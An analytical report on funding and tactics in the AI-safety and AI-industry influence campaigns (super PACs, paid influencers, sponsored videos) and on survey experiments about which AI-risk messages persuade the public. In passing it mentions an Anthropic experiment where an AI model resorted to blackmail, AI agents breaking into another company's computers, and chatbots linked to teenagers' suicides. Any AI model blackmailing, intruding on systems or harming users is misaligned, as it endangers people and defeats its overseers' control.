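The comparison favours private briefings, but both writers disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. One of their examples also counts against that conclusion. In a campaign that began in 2005, Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and Britain had a binding climate law by 2008. Signing ControlAI's statement is a much smaller commitment for a politician than casting a vote. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs did propose letting ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered the proposal by May.

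The post also makes a good argument for going to the public, which is that a small group can't match the AI industry's access to ministers but can try to make voters care. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

### What the safety groups pay for

ControlAI pays to reach other people's audiences because its own is small. The videos on its YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, defends this spending by citing a "massive awareness gap" and the number of people who now get their information from online creators.

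On its website, ControlAI reports more than 150 million views, 140,000 public signatures and 50,000 messages to lawmakers. These figures measure reach and effort but don't show that anyone changed their mind. The messages may not have achieved much. British supporters sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza and a co-author credit those emails with winning only five to ten of the lawmakers' signatures.

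Hank Green, SciShow's best-known presenter, said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He defended the sponsored episode as part of exposing viewers to a variety of views, and has interviewed critics of AI hype without a sponsor. His candour is unusual, and it shows that viewers should not assume a presenter shares the fears of the group that paid for the video.

Other safety groups pay creators to develop their own material. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, a subject that covered job losses as well as catastrophe.

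At the event that closed the fellowship, Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, said his video about an Anthropic experiment did badly when its title mentioned blackmail. He changed the word to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. Nobody could tell from the title that the experiment used an invented scenario.

Species also joined the largest of these campaigns. On 3 October 2026 a coalition of creators called Team Human asked its followers to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, which supported the campaign, announced that the creators had more than 300 million subscribers between them. That total counts a person once for each of the channels they follow. George Creel's committee counted the audiences for its speeches in a similar way. Five days into the campaign, the centre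 had not announced how many people had signed.

The centre also held a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes and an invitation-only retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators and media executives. Its president, Devin Kim, defended these projects by arguing that the public has had no meaningful say in how companies develop AI. He is right, and signatures that reach legislators give people some voice, but people could only sign or ignore a sentence that campaigners had already written.

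Humans First is a harder case because it changed hands. In March 2026 it brought left-wing and right-wing activists together in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced the group's origins to a Center for AI Safety project and to early money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. Some Trump allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", a campaign that hides its rich backers behind a grassroots image.

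Kremer replied that Humans First had separated from the centre before she joined, that Moskovitz had not funded the centre for several years, and that she had taken no money from him. She said she had got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. All of this may be true, and conservatives do not need a donor to tell them to worry about their children, but a group that calls itself grassroots should tell new members who started it.

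### Super PACs and nonprofits

The largest sums go into elections, mostly through two kinds of organisation. One is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money to elect or defeat federal candidates (Congressional Research Service, *Super PACs in Federal Elections*). It may not give money directly to candidates or parties, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

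A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit whose main purpose must be social welfare. It can campaign on issues and do some election work without having to reveal its donors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the public may see only the nonprofit's name. Critics call money given this way "dark money".

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation campaign through super PACs and nonprofits. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with a nonprofit arm called Build American AI, wants national AI rules that leave companies plenty of freedom, and it opposes separate state laws. It says it aims to fight policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States.

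Public First runs super PACs that support AI regulation and has a nonprofit called Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while groups opposed to regulation raised vast sums, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

| Group | Legal form | Known money | What it reports as success |
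|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC network | More than $140 million, mainly from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, their firm, and Greg Brockman and his wife | Candidates elected |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | About $50 million in hand; most donors unknown | "Grassroots" supporters signed up |
| Public First and Public First Action | Super PACs and a nonprofit | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic | Candidates elected |
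| ControlAI | Nonprofit | Private donations | Views, signatures, lawmakers' support |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | Past grants from Open Philanthropy | Creators' combined subscribers |

The total for Leading the Future comes from Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*, and the total for Public First Action comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Half of Public First Action's money comes from Anthropic, so the campaigns are partly a fight between two sets of AI companies and investors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* points out that Public First Action called its work a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was worth $380 billion.

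Even with the required label, voters would have trouble working out who was behind the advertisements, because the groups spend through committees whose names don't refer to AI. Leading the Future uses "Think Big" and "American Mission", and Public First uses "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values".

Both networks claimed success after the November elections. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, and so did 10 of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely withdrew. Only 5% of their direct spending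 went to contested general-election races.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He came second in the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law. The technology critic Molly White thought the spending against Bores was mainly meant to warn other politicians, and his defeat was enough to do that.

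Industry support may have become a burden in some places. Leading the Future's allies spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat her party had expected to keep. Brockman had already withdrawn a planned $25 million gift in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

### Buying a grassroots movement

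Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reports that the leaders of Leading the Future planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within months. Their main defence of the spending is the promise they made when Build American AI launched, which was to promote AI's benefits for workers and communities and to "expose and challenge" misinformation from ideological groups.

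Build American AI later said it had more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, or about a dollar per supporter, on advertisements to collect people's contact details. In the advertisements, the group urged people to help the country "beat China". In some, it also demanded that Congress act, which could give the impression that it wanted strict regulation, but its website offered a model letter for asking lawmakers to remove unnecessary rules.

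The people on the list are probably real, and some may care a great deal, but clicking on an advertisement takes little commitment. A politician who hears about half a million supporters will probably assume they are more committed than that. The same doubt applies to ControlAI's 140,000 signatures, since ControlAI also pays for videos that direct viewers to it.

In 2026 Build American AI turned to data centres, which had become a serious problem for the industry in the midterms. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* describes a campaign of advertising, research and local organising that would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) quotes one of the group's posts, which began, "Data centers are not evil."

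The group's fuller argument is more reasonable than that slogan. The group says that the country needs data centres to lead in AI, that communities must benefit first, and that companies should pay for the power and infrastructure they use, as Texas has begun to require. A promise to pay is better than most promises in the AI debate because residents can check whether a company has agreed to pay for a new power line.

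*Manufactured consent* (Siewert, 2026) reports a less open effort in Wisconsin, where a public relations consultant was recruiting people to promote a data centre in Port Washington that will serve OpenAI. People had to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could apply. Charles Rathmann, a software analyst whom the consultant approached, refused partly because the posts would carry no label. The effort reminded him of Walter Lippmann's "manufacture of consent". It is not clear who was paying, and nothing connects the recruiting to Build American AI.

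### One Instagram post

On 1 April 2026, Melissa Strahle, a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted a video about investing in American technology to keep the country's lead in innovation and jobs. WIRED reported that she had marked it as an advertisement without naming the advertiser. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* later reported that the caption had changed to mention a partnership with Build American AI.

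If this was a commercial advertisement, the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) apply. An influencer must disclose a connection with the seller if it could affect how much people trust her and a significant minority of them would not expect it. She must also describe the connection clearly enough for them to judge how much it matters. The guides define "product" broadly enough to include a whole industry, so praise for American AI could count as endorsing a product.

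Strahle's followers could tell from the word "ad" that somebody had paid. But the FTC advises influencers that they should probably also name the sponsor if its identity is unclear and would matter to the audience, and the original caption did not meet that standard. The FTC's guides do not have the force of law, though the agency can take action under the general ban on deceptive advertising.

However, the FTC has no authority over political advertisements, and Build American AI exists to influence policy. The FEC requires many online political advertisements to name their sponsor, but in 2023 it exempted posts by paid influencers (Weber, 2026, *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*), and Strahle was not promoting a candidate in any case. She may well have disclosed more than any regulator could have required.

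Followers could not know from the original caption that the sponsor was a political group in a network fighting state AI laws, or that family influencers were posting very similar lines for the same client. The new caption names the group, so anyone who looks it up can learn that it is political. They still can't find out who ultimately paid, because Build American AI keeps its donors secret. OpenAI and Palantir both denied funding the group, although OpenAI's president is a major donor to the super PAC behind it.

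The next stage of the campaign was about China. A marketing agency offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video, according to WIRED's report, as excerpted in *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies. One suggested script began, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", and continued with a warning that China might get personal data from the speaker and her children.

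Competition with China is real, and supporters of the campaign's message argue that the country must invest heavily to stay ahead. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that some creators turned the work down because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China. The script's worst feature is the phrase "I just learned", which presents a client's talking point as something a mother found out for herself. The EPA did much the same when it wrote "I support EPA's efforts" for people to post as their own words.

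Such payments are common in both parties. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026) reports that only four states require influencers to disclose paid political posts, and only in state and local races. TikTok bans paid political posts, which can make disclosure worse. One influencer paid by a candidate for governor of California said they agreed to put the disclosure in the comments so that TikTok would not remove his video. Some of that campaign's disclosures ended up in a hidden section for offensive comments.

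The Campaign Legal Center, which works for stricter campaign finance rules, asked the FEC in October 2025 to require "paid for by" labels on influencers' political advertisements. Such a rule would help most with posts about candidates. It might not cover a post like Strahle's, which promotes an industry's political aims without mentioning an election.

When paid posts are not labelled, outsiders have to find other ways to trace them. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* followed the tracking addresses hidden in shortened links and found more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to share articles about AI. The links pointed to a marketing company called Urban Legend, which declined to comment. Most of the articles favoured the industry or opposed regulation, and three were cautious about AI. One post named Build American AI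 as its sponsor, but most gave no sign of payment. The links are good evidence of who ran the campaigns, but they do not show who paid for most of them.

### Who pays for the news

Some of the articles behind those links were probably advertisements too. Trending Politics, a conservative site, published five of them and filed four as "Sponsored". A reader who clicked a paid recommendation could therefore arrive at a paid article and think two independent people agreed.

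Donors who worry about AI also pay for journalism, usually more openly. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit whose donors have included Open Philanthropy, pays for reporters to work at established news organisations and publishes Transformer, which investigated Build American AI's list of supporters. The Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies, publishes Model Republic. Both publications' reporting on the industry's campaigns relies on advertising records and web links that others can check, so their funding is not a reason to dismiss it. But donors can affect what reporters spend their time on without changing any article, and a publication with safety donors has less reason to look for embarrassing facts about safety groups.

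AI companies also have financial ties to the news organisations that cover them. NPR ended its report on AI money in the midterms, which WYSU carried, by disclosing that Anthropic supports NPR financially. The report in The Philadelphia Inquirer on safety groups' influencers includes a note that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. These short notices let readers look for bias themselves.

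### Did donors buy the alarm?

In November 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed the difference on "propaganda money".

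The comparison cannot support that conclusion. China and the United States differ in press freedom, recent economic growth and many other things that could affect attitudes to technology. Both percentages appear in Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which took them from an Ipsos survey, and other results from that survey weaken Sacks's conclusion. The figure was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, so Americans were not unusually pessimistic compared with people in other rich Western countries. American optimism had also risen by four points since 2022, while the donors were spending heavily.

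The spending total is also a poor measure of propaganda because it doesn't isolate what donors spent on persuading the public. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion covers efforts to study the risk as well as reduce it, and a grant for technical research at a university is not public persuasion. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, arrived at $5.9 billion over six years, but its total has the same problem because it includes left-leaning political causes and general grantmaking.

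Open Philanthropy answered that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and believes the technology could do enormous good. Weiss-Blatt described the network as "top down", while Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, thought it "more fragmented and less sinister". Both could be partly right, since organisations can depend on the same donor without coordinating what they say.

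The timing of the polls doesn't fit Sacks's claim well. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose sharply only once, between 2022 and 2023. Donors had been paying to influence experts and officials for years before that, and the big push to fund creators and sponsored videos came afterward. The most obvious change between the two surveys was the spread of ChatGPT, which came out about two weeks before the 2022 survey and was tried by millions of people over the following months.

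A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. In 2023, before that year's Pew survey, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Both groups had large donors, and journalists around the world covered both documents. The documents may have contributed to the jump at very little cost per reader. Gallup's figures are also consistent with some effect, because the share of Americans who saw more harm than good in AI rose between 2025 and 2026, as the paid videos spread. But data centres, AI-assisted hacking and fears about jobs were in the news over the same period.

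The public's worries are further evidence against Sacks. The donors he named care most about extinction, but the Seismic Foundation, a safety group run by marketing veterans, found that the public ranked it lowest among possible concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships. If the donors paid to alarm the public, most of the resulting alarm was about other things. The industry also spent heavily on its own message in 2026, yet two-thirds of voters still expected AI to do more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll that NDTV Profit cites.

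Given this evidence, donors probably didn't create most of the public's unease, but they may have increased it. A campaign that reached some towns before others would make it easier to tell. Team Human launched everywhere at once, but ControlAI and Build American AI could still stagger their advertising this way. Until someone does, both sides can count views and names but won't know whether they have persuaded anyone.

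## Which messages about AI risk change minds

Campaigners and academics have run many survey experiments on warnings about AI. The best-known result, that warnings about extinction fail, comes from a study of which messages people prefer. Experiments that measured whether people changed their minds had different results.

### Eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and they openly hope to build public demand for regulation. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, and surveyed 1,063 people online on 20 and 21 October 2025.

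Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Market researchers call this best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. If people rated each message out of ten instead, some would give nearly everything an eight, and their ratings would barely distinguish the messages. Best-worst scaling forces people to choose, and choosing from four messages is much easier than ranking all 18.

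Each person answers 15 questions with four messages each, and so sees each of the 18 messages 3.3 times on average. Trippenbach and colleagues don't state their scoring formula, but the simplest one subtracts the number of times people picked a message as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divides by the number of times they saw it. In the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked a message as best 1,400 times and as worst 350 times, its score would be (1,400 − 350) ÷ 3,500, or 0.30. Scores run from −1, if people always pick a message as worst, to +1, if they always pick it as best. A message that people pick at random scores about zero.

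Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children did about equally well, so their exact wording seemed to matter little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and people were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, which came last. The lower rankings are less certain than the top ones, because one weak message can greatly lower the average of a theme with only three. For example, the mental health theme would have averaged about zero without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

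Responses varied by group. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality, and Trump voters were among the few groups that responded well to messages about weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the lowest theme "across all demographics".

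Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to what relates to their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence that any of these affects how people respond to messages about AI. The explanation about death does not fit their results well, because the theme that came second, children, also reminded people of death. Focus group participants who talked about children kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The explanation about people's own lives is more convincing, since most adults have had a job and know a child.

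The paper also draws on an earlier Seismic survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The researchers used 15 questions to sort respondents into 20 groups, and recommended two as the easiest to mobilise. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, join protests and fear for their jobs. "World Guardians" are older and richer, and worry more about society than about themselves. These groups are useful for finding volunteers, but campaigners can't learn from them who can be won over, because the researchers picked them partly for being already worried and politically active.

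### Compelling compared with what?

In best-worst scaling, every "best" pick comes with a "worst" pick, so the scores of all 18 messages average zero. The scores therefore rank the messages against each other but don't measure whether any of them would lead people to protest or sign a petition.

People in the study could pick a message as the most compelling without changing their minds or doing anything. A man who already worries about his job may well pick a message about jobs because he agrees with it. He has then learned nothing from it, and may be no more likely to sign a petition than before. A message about extinction might be new to him and shift his opinion, but he might still pick the one about jobs.

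The focus groups gave the researchers another reason for caution. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The winning theme might therefore lead more people to retrain than to contact their representative.

The study is good evidence that in October 2025 Americans found everyday harms more compelling than extinction. To find out whether a warning changes beliefs, researchers have to compare people who received it with similar people who did not, or at least measure the same people's beliefs before and after.

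### Extinction warnings do change beliefs

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. The three experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with opening lines, one group about AI's existential risk, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in quality of writing.

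The existential headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about what would happen if one reader in four moved up a single step. That effect is small, but it came from reading five headlines. It was weaker on a ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 could easily have been chance after correcting for the number of tests.

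Longer reading probably changes minds more. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) paid Americans with no background in computing to read seven or eight pages of articles and answer questions before and afterwards. One group got a "Doomsday" packet, with extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of the blackmail experiment. The researchers kept only people who passed a reading test, which left 97 in this group.

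These readers' rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers calculated that this result was about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had an effect than if it had none. Confidence that testing can make AI safe also fell, from 2.17 to 1.85. Readers did not change their minds about whether AI would replace human workers or how much users and developers are to blame when AI does harm.

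The Doomsday readers agreed slightly less after reading that people might lose control of AI, probably because the researchers asked different questions the second time. They first asked about mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and later about stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn an advanced system off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points in the Doomsday group, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 among people who had read neutral articles. Relative to those readers, the Doomsday group had probably become more worried about losing control.

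The question about society is more reliable because its wording stayed the same. Readers of neutral articles became slightly more positive about AI, so the gap between them and the Doomsday group was about half a point. But participants were paid to read eight pages about AI catastrophe, which few people would otherwise do, and some may have guessed which answers the researchers expected.

A talk can also change minds, at least among people who choose to attend. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely 89 people thought it was, before and after the event, that AI would cause extinction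 or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The average estimate rose by only about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. The people who knew least changed their answers the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

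This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because there was no comparison group and the audience had chosen to attend an event about human extinction. Before Soares began, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. About 180 people attended, and anyone who left in annoyance did not fill in the second survey. Soares also helped analyse the effect of his own talk. Still, the result fits the view that people are easiest to persuade the first time they hear an argument.

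A three-minute article had a larger effect in *Effective AI Outreach*, in which Wilson reports testing short explainers on 100 people. The article compared humanity to a child who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it, without being able to tell which applicants are honest. After reading it, 52% became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. The sample was small, and Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, hoped for this result, so the figures justify little more than running a bigger experiment.

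These studies contradict the idea that people simply shut out warnings about extinction, but none of them shows that extinction is the best subject for a campaign.

### Do they crowd out present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings accept that the warnings persuade people, and object to them for that reason. They fear that someone who worries about killer machines will stop caring about biased software or faked pornography. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test whether this happens.

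Headlines about existential risk had mixed effects on how people viewed AI's present harms in three experiments. In the first, people who read these headlines became more likely to think AI could cause present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third, larger experiment found a difference of 0.11 in the other direction, which was indistinguishable from zero. In all three, people stayed more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

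The claim in the paper's title that the stories "do not distract" is a little firmer than the researchers' conclusion, which is that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. That conclusion seems right, since people can worry about two things at once.

A parliamentary committee cannot easily hold two hearings at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments do not establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The charge that AI companies talk about extinction to keep lawmakers busy is about institutions like these committees, so testing it would require counting hearings, grants and laws.

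### Does wording matter?

The Doomsday packet was a side experiment for Hou and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know whether it matters when writers describe AI as if it were a person. Critics have long complained that words such as "thinks" and "decides" make people overestimate the technology. The researchers wrote two versions of neutral articles about chatbots and recommendation systems. They wrote in one version that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

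The 718 people who read these articles had nearly the same opinions afterward, whichever version they read. For a single article, the content seems to matter much more than the choice of verbs. A small effect could still build up over years of reading about machines that think, but the researchers did not test that.

The pictures that accompany news stories about AI may not matter much either. In the survey experiment in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Adding images of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing machines from films made no difference.

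FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. The institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to explain social problems, worked with 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024. The research included interviews, group discussions and survey experiments (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026).

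That advice is compatible with the Seismic study, in which messages about jobs and children did better when they stressed the risk. A campaigner can describe a serious danger without calling it inevitable. Both "AI may take your job" and "AI may take your job unless Congress acts" frighten people, but the second also gives them a reason to do something.

### How long does it last, and who is speaking?

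The experiments on AI warnings all measured people's opinions right after they read or heard a message. None measured them again a week later, so the effects may have faded before anyone could act on them.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that this happens often. During the 2006 election for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues arranged for one candidate's television advertisements to start at random times in different cities. The advertisements clearly raised his support, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or two. The effects of conversations can last longer. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that canvassers in Miami had reduced voters' prejudice against transgender people by talking with them for about ten minutes and asking about the voters' own experiences. The change was still there three months later. If the effects of AI warnings fade as quickly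 as those of the advertisements, a campaign would have to repeat the warnings constantly or time them just before a vote.

There is even less evidence about who should deliver a warning. Hoes and Gilardi deliberately wrote all their headlines in the style of one newspaper, and nobody can tell how much of the shift at Harvard came from Soares and how much from his argument. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by showing people the same warning, attributed at random to a chief executive, a professor, a former employee or a senator.

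How persuasive a message is may not depend only on how much people trust the speaker. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued that courts should have more power, but not when he argued that they should have less. People gave him credit for arguing against his own interests. An AI executive who asks for limits on his own company could be more persuasive for the same reason, but only if the audience believes that the limits would hurt his interests.

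### Did September 2026 change this?

Jacob Coxon's warning and the others of September 2026 were about extinction, and they got enormous attention. This is some evidence against the argument Trippenbach and colleagues had made that people tend to dismiss such messages. They had pointed out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the one-sentence statement of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered Adam Raine's suicide.

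But people can pay attention to a warning without agreeing with it. The best way to find out whether the warnings changed minds would be to compare answers to the same question about extinction from just before and just after them. No pollster appears to have published such a comparison, and the questions in the 2026 polls on extinction differ too much in wording to substitute for one.

The closest comparison between Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's late-September poll is on whether AI is developing too fast. The share of Americans who thought so barely changed, but people who already held that view could have become much more afraid of AI without changing their answer.

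A daily survey could do better. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that asks American adults the same question every day and publishes the results. By 31 May 2026 it had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people. With only about 11 people per estimate, a single day's figure is close to useless, but anyone could combine the estimates from the weeks before 8 September and compare them with those from the weeks after. This would show whether people had become less willing to see AI developed further, but not what they were afraid of.

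People seem to rank their worries about AI much as they did before. In September and October, more Americans still worried about misuse, hacking and lost jobs than about extinction, which is consistent with the Seismic study. So the events probably showed that extinction can hold the public's attention, but didn't make it the public's main concern.

Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction was too abstract because people had no experience to connect it with. This may also explain why warnings did better in 2026 than in 2025. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into another company's computers, and employees of AI companies were describing their fears in public. Repeating the survey with the same 18 messages would show whether existential risk had risen from last place, and would cost very little.

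### Did opinion split by party?

President Trump began calling the warnings a hoax on 14 September. When a party's leader takes a side on an issue that voters have not thought much about, many supporters usually follow. Researchers had already warned that this could happen with AI. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, described a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues in July. They found that people's beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divisions, which politicians could easily exploit.

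Public First was conducting a poll for Politico when Trump posted. The poll ran from 13 to 15 September and classified people as right or left by their 2024 vote. Blaze Media published the results.

| Opinion | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk that it will | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk that it will | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 44% | 58% |
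| Continue AI development | 40% | 28% |

Blaze Media was nearly right to conclude that both sides have the same fear, though 72% of people on the left saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% on the right. They differed more about what to do. On the left, twice as many people wanted to pause development as wanted to continue it, while the right was almost evenly divided. These results fit the president's argument about China better than his claim of a hoax.

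Polls taken after Trump's posts differ on how far apart the parties were. CBS News surveyed people from 16 to 18 September and reported that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship. A week later, AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI was developing too fast. The pollsters asked different questions, so the results don't show that the parties moved apart in that week. Without August figures by party for the AP-NORC question, nobody can tell how much of the gap Trump caused.

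The parties can also diverge without Trump's influence. An Associated Press poll covered by Common Dreams found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, compared with about half of independents and four in ten Republicans. The results came out only two days after Trump's first posts, so they are very unlikely to reflect a reaction to the posts. Yet about 60% of people in every party supported limits on new data centres, perhaps because data centres raise electricity bills for nearby residents of all parties.

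### Choosing a message because it alarms people

A campaign that knows which messages work will be tempted to use them whether or not they describe its real concern. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI and invests in AI companies, objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI" and then spread them. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them.

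Ng describes a large study by a British group whose results were much like Seismic's. Warnings about extinction had failed, while warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. He agrees that these harms are serious, but he expects campaigners to exaggerate them. He thinks this has already happened with data centres, which he considers far less harmful to the environment than the public believes. He also thinks it has happened with layoffs that companies blame on AI when they had hired too many people. He compares the result to the fear of nuclear power. He says that oil companies encouraged this fear, and that it led countries to burn more fossil fuel, which killed millions of people.

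Nirit Weiss-Blatt had complained about message testing earlier. According to a summary of her argument in the newsletter Ben's Bites, two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and Existential Risk Observatory, tested which stories best convinced people that AI would cause extinction, and tailored them by age, gender and politics. This is less troubling than what Ng describes, because the two groups were looking for the best way to say what they already believed, and his concern is with groups that look for a different claim to make.

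Campaigners who use surveys to choose their messages can argue that everyone who communicates well chooses what to mention. A doctor who wants a 16-year-old to stop smoking may talk about bad breath and getting worse at football instead of lung cancer at 60. She cares more about the cancer, but the bad breath is real, and quitting helps with both. Campaigners also learn from surveys what the public cares about, which they ought to know.

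Trippenbach and colleagues think public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and clear liability for harm, and that these rules would later help prevent a catastrophe too. They concede that the anger might lead only to age limits for chatbots. The broader kind of rule does have public support. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

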